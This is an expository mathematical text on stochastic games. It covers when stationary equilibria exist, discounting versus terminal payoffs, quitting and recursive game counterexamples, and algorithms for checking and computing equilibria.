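Kehagias and colleagues state a stronger result, that the game has a pure stationary equilibrium. Their proof starts from a discounted version with one-off payments, which has a stationary equilibrium by Fink's theorem. Each player's one-shot payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so some pure choice is always a best reply. From this they conclude that the equilibrium can be made pure. But replacing one player's mixture with a pure choice can change the other players' best replies. The keep-or-send game, for example,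 has the same linearity but no pure equilibrium under average payoffs.

The proof has another gap where it returns to the undiscounted game with γ held fixed. It assumes that a deviation that makes a player more likely to win also raises their discounted payoff. This may be false if the deviation delays the win. In the earlier example, waiting leads to a higher payoff but is worth less when γ is below 17/18. The proof therefore does not establish that a pure equilibrium always exists.

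With one dollar each, it does exist. The only choice comes in the first round, since one player is then eliminated and the other two must play each other. Let a be player 1's probability of beating player 2, and b the probability of beating player 3. If chance selects player 1, challenging player 2 leads to overall victory with probability

ab / (1 − b(1 − b)),

and challenging player 3 does so with probability ab/(1 − a(1 − a)). Player 1 should therefore challenge the opponent against whom the odds are further from even. After a win, player 1 has two dollars against one and can lose a dollar and win it back. The probability of doing so is highest against an evenly matched opponent.

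If a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, player 1 should start with player 2, even though player 2 will probably win. Player 1's chance of overall victory is then 0.079, compared with 0.066 from starting with player 3. The best choice doesn't depend on what the other players do, so a pure equilibrium exists.

With four or more dollars, play can return to earlier states, and the best choice of opponent may depend on the choices that others would make there. Kehagias and colleagues computed equilibria for games with nine dollars. In one of them, each player beats one opponent 10% of the time and the other 90% of the time. A player who chose opponents by tossing a fair coin would lower their chance of winning by about 0.20. With some other winning probabilities, the same change lowers each player's chance by less than 0.004.

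In the shooting contests of *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (2024), play cannot return in this way. The paper also states that a pure stationary equilibrium exists. The player whose turn it is must shoot at one of the others, and the last survivor wins. If each player's accuracy is the same against every target, a pure equilibrium follows by induction on the number of survivors. A miss leads to the same situation whoever the target was, so the shooter should choose the target whose elimination leaves the game that is best for the shooter. That game has fewer players, so its equilibrium is already known from the earlier steps of the induction. With three players of different accuracy, each shoots at the more accurate of the other two.

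The encoding also matters in the gambling game. The three winning probabilities always add up to 1, so one player can gain only at the others' expense. With restarts, the average payoffs add up to 1 divided by the mean length of a round, which gives the players a common interest in short rounds. Kehagias and colleagues also suggest a discounted variant in which a player who goes broke pays 1. Players who cannot win would then try to lose as late as possible, and two of them might agree to play only against the third. Each could enforce the agreement by threatening to retaliate if the other broke it, but retaliation requires remembering past choices.

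### A stopping game with accidents

In the following game, two players simultaneously choose whether to stop or wait:

| | Player 2 stops | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Player 1 waits | 2 and 1 | accident with probability d, otherwise play continues |

Each player wants the game to end but would rather have the other stop it. An accident ends the game with a payoff of 0 for both. If d is positive, every pair of actions has some chance of ending the game, so it is certain to end.

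Let both players stop with probability p at each stage. Under discounting, a terminal payoff reached after the current stage counts γ times its amount, so a player who stops gets γ. A player who waits gets 2γ if the other stops. If neither stops, the game continues with probability 1 − d, and its continuation is worth γ to a player who is indifferent between the two actions. Indifference therefore requires

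γ = γ × (2p + (1 − p)(1 − d)γ).

With c = (1 − d)γ, this becomes 1 = 2p + (1 − p)c, so

p = (1 − c)/(2 − c).

The same formula holds without discounting (γ = 1) if d is positive. If c is below 1, there are also two pure stationary equilibria, in which one player always stops and the other always waits. The player who stops gets less, but waiting would only delay or endanger the payoff of 1.

Accidents and discounting enter the formula only through c. If an accident happens with probability 0.1 and the players do not discount, c = 0.9 and p = 1/11. If there are no accidents and γ = 0.9, c and p have the same values as before. We therefore cannot tell from the players' probability of stopping whether they face a risk of accident or discount future payoffs.

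Play does differ between the two games. With accidents, the game lasts 121/31 stages (about 3.9) on average under the symmetric equilibrium, and it ends in an accident with probability 10/31. The mean terminal payoff is 1 for each player. With discounting and no accidents, a player always ends the game eventually. The game then lasts about 5.8 stages on average, and the mean terminal payoff is 31/21 (about 1.48), but the delay reduces its discounted value to 0.9.

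### Discounting as a chance of ending

Instead of a discount factor, Shapley's original model had a positive chance of play stopping after every stage, and players added up their rewards (Hansen, Koucký and colleagues, 2012, *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games*). According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, this condition ensures that play ends with probability 1 and that expected payoffs are finite. Shapley presented discounting as an alternative formulation. Later research studied games that never end, including *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, which contrasts these games with Shapley's.

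To see why the formulations are equivalent, suppose that the game stops with probability 1 − γ after every stage, whatever the players do. The probability of reaching stage t is then its discount weight, γᵗ⁻¹, so the expected sum of rewards is the unnormalised discounted sum. Stage t is the last with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, so the normalised discounted payoff is the expected reward in the last stage.

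This turns every discounted game into one that is certain to end and pays only the last stage's reward, so Fink and Takahashi's theorem is a special case of the existence theorem for games that are certain to end. The stopping probability may also depend on the state and the players' actions. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* points out that Shapley had already noted this case. If the game stops with probability q after a stage with reward r, a terminal payoff of r/q can replace that reward, since its expected value is also r. Hansen and colleagues recount that Hugh Everett showed that Shapley's games are a special case of games that pay only at the end.

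Certain termination is weaker than Shapley's condition because it allows stages at which the game has no chance of ending, as long as the players cannot avoid the terminal states forever. In the gambling game, for example, play cannot end in the next round while all three players have money.

The chance of ending also explains why discounting makes players put off losses. For a player who expects to lose 1, each stage of delay brings a chance of 1 − γ that the game will end with a payoff of 0 before the loss occurs. If the players have different discount factors, however, a single random ending cannot represent them all. Each player would need a separate random event that cancels only that player's future payoffs while the others play on.

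## Terminal payoffs when the players can keep the game going

In a *recursive game*, the players receive rewards only at terminal states, but they may be able to avoid those states forever, as in a negotiation that never ends. The model must therefore also specify a payoff for endless play, which we take to be 0. Without discounting, this is no real restriction, because one can subtract a player's payoff for endless play from all of that player's other payoffs, as *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* notes for stopping games.

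The existence proof for games that are certain to end relies on the matrix I − Q being invertible under every profile. If some profile keeps play away from the terminal states forever, I − Q is not invertible for that profile, and the mean terminal payoffs can change discontinuously as the profile varies. Discounted payoffs are still continuous, so a stationary equilibrium exists for every γ below 1. However, the limit of these equilibria as γ tends to 1 may not be an equilibrium of the undiscounted game.

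### A limit that pays nothing

In the stopping game from the previous section, each player wants the other to stop. Without accidents, each player stops with probability p = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) in the symmetric discounted equilibrium. The last column of the table shows what each player would receive on average from the same strategies without discounting.

| γ | Probability of stopping | Discounted payoff | Mean terminal payoff |
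|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0909 | 0.9 | 1.476 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 1.498 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.999 | 1.500 |
| Limit of the strategies | 0 | – | 0 |

As the players become more patient, they stop less often and the game lasts longer. Delay therefore makes their discounted payoff about a third lower than the mean terminal payoff, however close γ is to 1. The discounted payoff tends to 1, but the strategies tend to "never stop", which gives a payoff of 0. Either player could then get 1 by stopping, so the limit is not an equilibrium.

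Without discounting, the game has no symmetric stationary equilibrium. If both players stop with the same positive probability p, each receives (3 − 2p)/(2 − p), but a player who switches to always waiting is sure to get 2. Switching gains the player 1/(2 − p), which is at least 1/2, so no symmetric stationary ε-equilibrium exists for ε below 1/2.

The game has one-sided equilibria, in which player 1 stops with any fixed positive probability and player 2 always waits, giving player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 2. The pure discounted equilibria, in which one player always stops and the other always waits, remain equilibria without discounting. Whether the limit argument works can therefore depend on which discounted equilibria one follows.

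### Nearly optimal strategies in zero-sum games

Hugh Everett proved in 1957 that, for every ε > 0, each player in a zero-sum recursive game has a stationary strategy that is within ε of optimal (as Asadi and Chatterjee state the result). This does not apply to the Big Match, which is not recursive because player 1 can earn rewards while waiting.

The following game shows that an exactly optimal strategy may not exist. Player 1 wants to run past player 2, who has one snowball. The table shows player 1's payoffs.

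| Player 1 | Player 2 holds | Player 2 throws |
|---|---|---|
| hide | play continues | 1 |
| run | 1 | 0 |

If player 1 runs with probability ε at each stage, player 1 wins with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever player 2 does. The value is therefore 1, but no strategy guarantees it, because player 2 can hold forever if player 1 never runs, and can otherwise throw at a stage where player 1 runs with positive probability. So the game has no exact equilibrium, even in strategies that use the history.

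At γ = 0.99, player 1's optimal strategy is to run with probability 1/11, which secures a discounted payoff of 0.9. Without discounting, the same strategy secures 10/11. As γ tends to 1, the probability of running tends to 0, and the limiting strategy, "always hide", guarantees nothing. Player 1 should therefore use the optimal strategy for some γ near 1 rather than the limit.

If a zero-sum game has one nonterminal state and player 1's terminal payoffs are all nonnegative, player 1 can secure a payoff arbitrarily close to v, the limit of the discounted values. Discounting never raises a nonnegative payoff, so a strategy that secures a certain discounted payoff secures at least as much without discounting.

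Player 2 can use a limit of optimal discounted strategies. Against this limit, any stationary reply by player 1 either ends the game with certainty or keeps it going forever. In the first case, the payoff is continuous at the limit, so it is at most v there because it is at most v along the sequence. In the second case, player 1 gets 0. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* uses the same argument, with several players in the role of player 2, to obtain stationary punishment strategies.

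### A turn-taking game with no stationary equilibrium

If the players' interests are only partly opposed, a stationary equilibrium may not exist even when just two players take turns. Hansen and Raskin (2019), in *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium*, give an example in which a player receives 1 for winning and 0 for losing:

| State | Who chooses | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
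| 1 | Player 1 | quit | both win (probability 1/2), both lose (1/4), or play moves to state 2 (1/4) |
| 1 | Player 1 | continue | play moves to state 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | quit | both win (1/4), both lose (1/2), or play moves to state 1 (1/4) |
| 2 | Player 2 | continue | play moves to state 1, but player 2 loses on the way with probability 1/4 |

If player 2 loses before play ends, play continues and player 1 can still win or lose. Player 1 also wins if play never ends, but player 2 does not, because a player who continues forever is certain to lose at some point.

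Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities with which the players quit. From state 1, player 1 wins with probability

(8p₁ + 4p₂ − 3p₁p₂) / (12p₁ + 12p₂ − 9p₁p₂)

unless both probabilities are 0, in which case player 1 is sure to win. If only player 1 ever quits, the formula gives 2/3, and if only player 2 does, it gives 1/3. Player 1's payoff therefore jumps to 1 at the point where nobody quits.

The jump determines player 1's best replies. If player 2 never quits, player 1 should never quit either. If p₂ is positive, someone will eventually quit successfully. Player 1 would rather be the one who does, so player 1 should always quit.

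Player 2's payoff has no jump. Let u be player 2's chance of winning from state 1. In state 2, continuing wins with probability 3u/4 and quitting with probability 1/4 + u/4, so continuing is better when u is above 1/2. If u is exactly 1/2, both actions win with probability 3/8. From state 1, player 2 then wins with probability

p₁/2 + (1 − 3p₁/4) × 3/8 = 3/8 + 7p₁/32,

which equals 1/2 when p₁ = 4/7. Player 2 should therefore always quit if p₁ is below 4/7 and never quit if it is above 4/7.

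The game has no stationary equilibrium. If player 2 never quits, player 1's best reply is never to quit, but then player 2 wants to quit. If player 2 quits with positive probability, player 1's best reply is always to quit, but then player 2 wants to continue.

An equilibrium exists if the players remember one bit of information, whether player 2 has already lost. Once player 2 has lost, player 2 has nothing at stake and can continue forever, so player 1 also continues and is sure to win. Before that, player 1 quits with probability 4/7 and player 2 with probability 1/4. Player 1 is then indifferent between quitting and continuing, because continuing brings a chance that player 2 loses, which makes player 1's win certain. The payoffs are 2/3 for player 1 and 1/2 for player 2.

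In a second equilibrium, player 1 always quits and player 2 quits only after losing. Player 1 gets 43/65, slightly less than 2/3, and player 2 gets 8/13. Player 2's choice after losing doesn't affect player 2's own payoff, but it changes how player 1 plays beforehand.

Hansen and Raskin's example answers a question that Piercesare Secchi and William Sudderth raised in 2002 about games in which each player wins by staying within a given set of states. Secchi and Sudderth had proved that such games always have an equilibrium in which the players' action probabilities depend only on the current state and on who has already lost. That equilibrium becomes stationary if the modeller includes who has already lost in the state, so whether a stationary equilibrium exists can depend on how the state is defined.

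The original game does have stationary ε-equilibria. Suppose player 1 always quits and player 2 quits with probability 0.01. Player 1 then has no better reply, because play can't go on forever, and player 2 could gain less than 0.001 by never quitting. Hansen and Raskin left open whether every game of Secchi and Sudderth's kind has stationary ε-equilibria.

### Turn-taking without chance

Hansen and Raskin's example needs random transitions. They note that a deterministic game between two players who take turns has a pure stationary equilibrium if each player wins by reaching certain states or by avoiding them. With more than two possible payoffs, existence can fail without chance. Boros, Gurvich and colleagues (2016), in *A three-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria*, give this example with three players:

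| Position | Who moves | Options |
|---|---|---|
| A | Player 1 | go to B or D |
| B | Player 2 | go to C, or end with outcome 1 |
| C | Player 2 | go to D, or end with outcome 2 |
| D | Player 3 | go to C, or end with outcome 3 |

Play can go on forever only between C and D. The players rank the outcomes as follows:

- Player 1 likes outcome 2 and endless play best, then outcome 1, then outcome 3.
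- Player 2 likes outcome 3 best, then outcome 1, then outcome 2, then endless play.
- Player 3 likes outcome 1 and endless play best, then outcome 3, then outcome 2.

The argument starts with positions C and D, where only players 2 and 3 move. If player 3 ends the game with positive probability at D, player 2 should always pass at C, since passing then guarantees outcome 3. But if player 2 always passes, player 3 should too, because player 3 prefers endless play. If player 3 always passes, player 2 must end the game at C to avoid endless play, but then player 3 would rather end it at D. So no pair of stationary strategies, pure or randomised, is an equilibrium from both positions.

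Each starting position has an equilibrium. If play starts at C, player 2 can end it immediately while player 3 plans to pass. If play starts at D, player 3 can end it immediately while player 2 plans to end it at C. The difficulty comes from requiring the same strategies to form an equilibrium from both positions. *On Nash-solvability of n-person graphical games under Markov's and a priori realizations* (2021) analyses small games of this form with randomised strategies.

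In the full game, existence fails even if play always starts at A. With pure stationary strategies, each possible result gives someone a reason to deviate:

- **Outcome 1.** If player 3 would end the game at D, player 2 can get outcome 3 by going through B and C to D. If player 3 would pass, player 1 can go to D and get either outcome 2 or endless play.
- **Outcome 2.** If play came through B, player 2 can end it there with outcome 1. If it came through D, player 3 can end it there with outcome 3.
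- **Outcome 3.** If player 2 would pass at C, player 3 can pass at D and get endless play. Otherwise, player 1 can go to B and get outcome 1 or 2.
- **Endless play.** Player 2 can end the game at B or C.

Boros and colleagues prove that randomising does not help, whether the players randomise at every visit or draw their moves once before play begins.

Again, one bit of memory is enough. Let player 1 go to B and player 2 go on to C and then D, where player 3 ends the game. If player 3 passes, player 2 ends the game on the second visit to C, which gives player 3 the worst outcome. A stationary strategy cannot treat the two visits to C differently, but it can approximate the threat. If player 2 ends the game with a tiny probability at every visit to C, then passing forever leads to outcome 2 with probability 1. This gives a stationary ε-equilibrium.

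Deterministic turn-taking games of this kind always have a pure stationary equilibrium when there are two players and a fixed starting position. An earlier counterexample, in *A four-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria in pure stationary strategies* (Gurvich and Oudalov, 2018), has four players and five terminal positions. In both counterexamples, some players prefer endless play to certain terminal outcomes. Boros and colleagues left open whether a pure stationary equilibrium always exists when endless play is the worst outcome for everyone. They conjecture that it does not, but one does exist if there are only two terminal positions or if each player controls only one position.

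### Three players who must take turns quitting

The recursive games so far without a stationary equilibrium still have stationary ε-equilibria. In *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (1997), János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and Koos Vrieze presented a game that does not. It is a *quitting game*: at each stage, all players simultaneously choose to continue or quit, and the game ends as soon as someone quits. The stopping game without accidents is a quitting game with two players. The payoffs of the three-player game, as Solan (2000), in *The Dynamics of the Nash Equilibrium Correspondence and n-Player Stochastic Games*, gives them, are:

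| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players are ordered in a circle, with player 1 following player 3. A player who quits alone gets 1, the next player gets 3 and the previous player gets 0.

In one equilibrium, the players take turns. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at the first stage, player 2 at the second and player 3 at the third, after which the cycle repeats. The expected payoffs at the first stage are 1, 2 and 1. If nobody quits, the expected payoffs at the second stage are 1, 1 and 2, since it is then player 2's turn.

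No player can gain by deviating. At the first stage, player 1 gets 1 by quitting and expects 1 from continuing. Player 2 expects 2 and would get only 1/2 by quitting. Player 3 expects 1 and would get 1 by quitting, whether or not player 1 quits. The same holds at later stages with the players' roles shifted.

To see why stationary strategies fail, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the players' probabilities of quitting at each stage. Quitting gives player 1 a payoff of 1, or 0 if player 3 quits at the same stage, so the expected payoff is 1 − p₃. Never quitting gives player 1 a payoff of 3 if player 3 quits alone, 0 if player 2 quits alone and 1 if they quit together. If p₃ is positive and at least as large as p₂, player 3 is at least as likely as player 2 to quit alone, so never quitting gives player 1 an expected payoff of at least 1, which is more than 1 − p₃.

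So if anyone else ever quits, player 1 is willing to quit only if p₂ is greater than p₃. In general, the next player in the circle must quit more often than the previous one. This rules out every stationary equilibrium:

- If nobody quits, each player can gain 1 by quitting.
- If only player 1 quits, player 3 gets 0 and can get 1 by quitting.
- If only players 1 and 2 quit, player 2 is willing to quit only if p₃ is greater than p₁, but p₃ is 0.
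- If all three quit, p₂ must exceed p₃, p₃ must exceed p₁ and p₁ must exceed p₂, which is impossible.

The other cases with one or two quitters follow by symmetry.

Making the quitting probabilities tiny does not give an ε-equilibrium either. Simultaneous quits are then so rare that only each player's share of the quits matters. If these shares are r₁, r₂ and r₃, player 1 gets about 3r₃/(r₂ + r₃) by never quitting and about 1 by quitting at once, so player 1 is willing to quit only if r₂ is at least 2r₃. Likewise, player 2 needs r₃ to be at least 2r₁, and player 3 needs r₁ to be at least 2r₂. Together, these conditions require r₂ to be at least 8r₂, which is impossible for shares that sum to 1. If the probabilities stayed away from zero as ε shrank, some of the ε-equilibria would converge to an exact stationary equilibrium, which we have ruled out.

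With discounting, the game does have a stationary equilibrium. In one at γ = 0.99, each player quits with probability about 0.0096. Without discounting, these strategies would give each player about 1.33, but a player who switched to never quitting would get about 1.50. The gain from switching does not shrink as γ approaches 1.

Solan shows that exact equilibria can disappear if player 1 gets slightly more than 1, say 1 + e, for quitting together with player 2, with corresponding changes for the other pairs. When it is player 2's turn to quit with probability 1/2, player 1 can now gain e/2 by quitting too. Player 2 can make this gain small by spreading the probability of 1/2 over many stages, so that a simultaneous quit is less likely at each, but the gain never reaches zero. Solan proves that, for small e, periodic δ-equilibria need longer and longer cycles as δ tends to 0.

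Every three-player quitting game has either a stationary ε-equilibrium or one in which at most one player may quit at each stage, according to *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems* (2017). This can fail with four players. *Quitting games* (Solan and Vieille, 2001) gives an example whose simplest equilibrium alternates between odd stages, when players 1 and 3 may quit, and even stages, when players 2 and 4 may quit. For small ε, the game has no ε-equilibrium in which every player's probability of quitting is always below ε. Unlike in three-player games, one therefore cannot obtain an equilibrium from discounted stationary equilibria by letting the players quit very rarely.

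Stationary ε-equilibria can also fail to exist with two players. Hansen and Raskin cite an example that Robert Samuel Simon published in 2006, which has no negative terminal payoffs. Solan and Vieille point out that two-player quitting games always have stationary ε-equilibria, so Simon's example cannot be a quitting game.

### When the players can end the game together

Solan and Vieille's December 2025 theorem, in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, gives history-dependent ε-equilibria for a class of games with one nonterminal state and positive terminal payoffs. Its condition concerns the action profiles that keep the game going. In one of their examples, a dash marks these profiles, and the other cells show the two players' payoffs if the game ends there:

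| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | – | – | 1/2 and 1/4 |
| **B** | – | 1/4 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/3 and 3/5 |
| **C** | – | 1/5 and 3/4 | 2/5 and 3/5 | 2/3 and 2/3 |

Two dashes belong to the same group if they are connected by a path of dashes in which each step changes only one player's action. Here, all five dashes form one group. A group is *rectangular* if it contains every combination of the actions that appear in it. This group uses three rows and three columns but has only five of the nine combinations, so it is not rectangular. The theorem applies if no group is rectangular.

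In a group that is not rectangular, two or more players can end the game by switching actions together, even though none of the switches would end it alone. For example, suppose player 1 plays A and player 2 plays a. The game continues if only player 1 switches to B or only player 2 switches to c, but it can end if both switch.

Requiring a joint switch to end the game also lets the players monitor each other. If each of two players switches with probability 0.01, both switch at the same stage once in 10,000 stages on average. By then, each has switched about 100 times, so the other can check whether the frequency is right and punish a deviation. If a single switch could end the game, the players would have no such record to check.

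The proof starts from a vector of payoffs that the players expect if the game continues, and works backwards by constructing a block of stages that comes before it. If every profile that keeps the game going has a player who would rather end it, the one-shot game has an equilibrium that may end play. If a player is indifferent at one of these profiles, and nobody else would rather end the game there, that player can end it with a small probability. The hard case is when everyone prefers the expected payoffs to what they could get by ending the game alone.

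In a quitting game, everyone would then continue, and the players might never receive what they expect. In Solan and Vieille's games, the players can use a joint switch to end the game with just enough probability to make one of them indifferent. The construction adds such blocks until the game is almost certain to end before the last one is over, so the expected payoffs it started from hardly matter.

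The game in the table has a much simpler equilibrium, in which player 1 plays A and B with probability 1/2 each and player 2 always plays c. Each player then gets 1/2. Earlier results already covered games with two or three players, so the theorem is new only for games with four or more. The theorem does not cover quitting games, because only one action profile keeps a quitting game going, and a single profile is a rectangular group.

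Solan and Vieille also announced a companion result that all recursive games with positive terminal payoffs, including those with several nonterminal states, have ε-equilibria if the players observe a public random signal. The abstract of *Correlated Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* states an earlier result for the same class, using signals drawn from the same probability distribution at every stage, whatever has happened before.

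In some games, the players can produce the signal themselves. *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive General Quitting Games* (2018) studies quitting games in which players may have several ways to continue. If at least two players do, an equilibrium payoff exists without an outside signal. Two such players can each randomise evenly between two ways of continuing, and everyone can see whether their choices match. Neither can change the odds of a match as long as the other randomises evenly. In an ordinary quitting game, each player has only one way to continue, so the players cannot create a signal this way.

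## Computing a stationary equilibrium and checking a proposed one

The fixed-point theorems guarantee that an equilibrium exists but do not give a practical way to find one. Checking a proposed profile is much easier, because each player's problem can be solved separately with the other players' strategies held fixed.

### Checking a profile under discounting

The check has four steps:

1. For each player i, compute the payoffs Vᵢ(s) that the profile yields from every state s.
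2. Fix the other players' strategies and average the rewards and transitions over their choices. Player i now faces a Markov decision process.
3. Solve this process to find the best payoff Bᵢ(s) from every state.
4. Find the largest gap Bᵢ(s) − Vᵢ(s) over all players and states. This is the smallest ε for which the profile is an ε-equilibrium.

If every gap is zero, the equilibrium is exact. If the game's data and the players' probabilities are rational numbers, the check takes polynomial time, because discounted decision processes can be solved in polynomial time, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes.

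In the equilibrium found earlier for the keep-or-send game at γ = 3/4, player 1 sends with probability 5/6 and player 2 with probability 1/3. Each player has a choice in only one state and is indifferent there, so every gap is 0 and so is ε.

Now round the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.3:

| Player | Starting state | Payoff from the profile | Best reply | Best payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
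| 1 | 1 | 1.1948 | always send | 1.2013 | 0.0065 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.6429 | always send | 1.6462 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5099 | always keep | 1.5170 | 0.0071 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.1090 | always keep | 1.1193 | 0.0104 |

The rounded profile is therefore a 0.0104-equilibrium. Rounding to 0.83 and 0.33 instead reduces ε to about 0.0011.

A quicker check avoids solving the decision processes. If no player can gain more than δ by deviating once and then returning to the profile, no deviation gains more than δ/(1 − γ). For the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, the largest one-shot gain is 0.0038, so the bound is 0.015.

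A profile with a small ε can be far from every exact equilibrium. If a single player chooses between rewards of 1 and 0.999 at every stage, always choosing 0.999 is a 0.001-equilibrium, but the only exact equilibrium is to always choose 1. The check measures only the gains from deviating, so a small ε establishes what Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues call a *weak* approximation. In a *strong* approximation, the probabilities are close to those of an exact equilibrium.

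### Average payoffs and terminal states

The four steps are the same under average payoffs, except that the decision processes use average rewards. If the players in the keep-or-send game round their equilibrium probabilities from 5/8 and 7/16 to 0.6 and 0.4, player 1 could raise their payoff from 1.212 to 1.227 by always sending, and player 2 could raise theirs from 1.104 to 1.118 by always keeping. The rounded profile therefore has an ε of about 0.015.

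The check also works for games with several recurrent classes. Filar and colleagues use two inequalities to confirm that a player's average payoffs v(s) are the best possible. For some list of numbers t(s), every state s and action a must satisfy

v(s) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

v(s) + t(s) ≥ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) t(s′).

The first inequality rules out actions that lead to states with a higher v on average. It always holds in a single-class game, because v is the same in every state. The second rules out higher rewards among states with the same v.

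If a game with terminal payoffs is certain to end, one can check a proposed equilibrium as under discounting, using the mean terminal payoffs as continuation payoffs. If play can go on forever, checking one-shot deviations is not enough. Suppose a player can stop for a payoff of −1 or wait, and endless waiting pays 0. A player who plans to stop gains nothing by waiting once and then stopping, but gains 1 by waiting forever. If the terminal payoff is modelled as a permanent payment, the second inequality fails for waiting, because it would require −1 + t(s) ≥ 0 + t(s).

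Rounding can also do more damage here. In the stopping game without accidents, it is an equilibrium for player 1 to stop with probability 0.004 and for player 2 always to wait. Rounding to two decimal places changes 0.004 to 0, so neither player ever stops. Both payoffs fall to 0, and either player could gain 1 by stopping.

### Turning the search into a minimisation problem

The checking conditions also lead to a way of finding equilibria. Filar and colleagues treat the strategies and a list of payoffs vᵢ(s) as unknowns in a nonlinear programme. With normalised payoffs, the programme minimises

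Σᵢ Σₛ [vᵢ(s) − (1 − γ) rᵢ(s) − γ Σ P(s, s′) vᵢ(s′)],

subject to the condition that, for every player i, state s and action a of that player,

vᵢ(s) ≥ (1 − γ) rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) vᵢ(s′).

Here rᵢ(s, a) and p(s′ | s, a) are averages over the other players' choices. In each state, each player's action probabilities must also be at least 0 and add up to 1.

The constraints make vᵢ(s) at least as large as the best payoff player i can get against the other players' strategies. Averaging the constraints over player i's own actions shows that no term of the objective is negative. If the objective is zero, the profile yields the payoffs vᵢ(s), so no player can do better by deviating. Conversely, an equilibrium and its payoffs make every term zero. Since every discounted game has a stationary equilibrium, the global minimum is always zero.

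If the objective has a positive value g, the profile is still an ε-equilibrium for some ε no greater than g/(1 − γ). In the keep-or-send game with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, using the best payoffs from the table as vᵢ(s) gives g = 0.0068 and a bound of 0.027 on ε.

However, the programme can have local minima that are not equilibria. Consider a game with one state and these rewards:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
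|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

The only stationary equilibrium is bottom and right. If player 1 plays bottom with probability s and player 2 plays right with probability t, the lowest possible value of the objective is

(1 − γ)(1 + s + t − 3st).

Top and left (s = t = 0) is a local minimum, because any small change from it raises this value. Player 2 could gain 1 there by playing right, but as t rises from 0, player 1's loss from playing top grows twice as fast as player 2's loss from playing left shrinks. A positive local minimum therefore doesn't show whether an equilibrium exists elsewhere, although its value still bounds ε.

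Gradient methods may not even reach a local minimum. *A Study of Gradient Descent Schemes for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2015) shows that its method converges to a point satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum. In its simulations of a terrain-exploration game, these points were equilibria, but the paper shows that they need not be. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (2014) gives stronger conditions that guarantee an equilibrium for any number of players, without the linear-independence requirement of an earlier two-player version.

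For average payoffs, Filar and colleagues have a similar programme, whose objective is zero exactly at the stationary equilibria, if there are any. But a small objective no longer guarantees a small ε. Suppose a single player can wait, with a reward of 0, or choose "good", which yields 1 forever, or "bad", which yields 0 forever. At each stage, the player waits with probability 1 − p and otherwise chooses "bad". The average payoff is 0, although choosing "good" would give 1, yet the programme allows v = 1 in the initial state with an objective of only p. The expected value of v falls by p in the first stage, but the falls add up to 1 in the long run.

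For zero-sum games, a simpler programme finds the stationary strategies that minimise the players' possible gains from deviating, summed over both players and all starting states. It works even if no equilibrium exists. In the Big Match the minimum is 1/2, which player 2 achieves by playing left half the time, whatever player 1's probability of stopping.

### Following a path from an easier game

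An alternative to searching for a minimum is to start with a game that is easy to solve and gradually change it into the original one. Herings and Peeters (2000), in *Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, choose an arbitrary stationary strategy for each player as a *prior*, or initial guess. For each t between 0 and 1, they define a game in which every player believes that, at each stage, the others follow the prior with probability 1 − t and their actual strategies with probability t. At t = 0, each player faces a separate decision process. At t = 1, the beliefs are correct and the game is the original one.

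In the keep-or-send game at γ = 3/4, let the prior be that each player sends with probability 1/2. If player 2's actual probability is y, player 1 believes it to be (1 − t)/2 + ty and sends when this is below 1/3. Player 2 believes that player 1 sends with probability (1 − t)/2 + tx and sends when this is above 5/6. The path is:

| t | Player 1 sends | Player 2 sends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
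| at 1/3 | rises from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| at 2/3 | 1 | rises from 0 to 1/4 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 1/2 + 1/(3t) | 1/2 − 1/(6t) |

At t = 1, the probabilities are 5/6 and 1/3, the equilibrium of the original game.

The path has a kink whenever an action comes into use or drops out. At an equilibrium, every action has either probability zero or a shortfall of zero compared with the best action. Herings and Peeters smooth the path by replacing these two quantities with one number α for each action. If α is positive, the action's probability is α² and its shortfall is 0. If α is negative, the probability is 0 and the shortfall is α². Standard software can then follow the path.

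For almost all rewards and priors, exactly one path starts at t = 0, and it leads to an equilibrium at t = 1. Any other path that reaches t = 1 has both ends there, so the remaining equilibria come in pairs. Almost all discounted games therefore have an odd number of stationary equilibria.

Herings and Peeters tested the method on five random games with three players, two states and two actions per player in each state. With γ = 0.95, it took 1.26 seconds on average. Using five different priors, they found an average of 1.6 equilibria per game. *The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure* adds penalty terms that keep every action in use along the path, which guarantees convergence for all finite discounted games.

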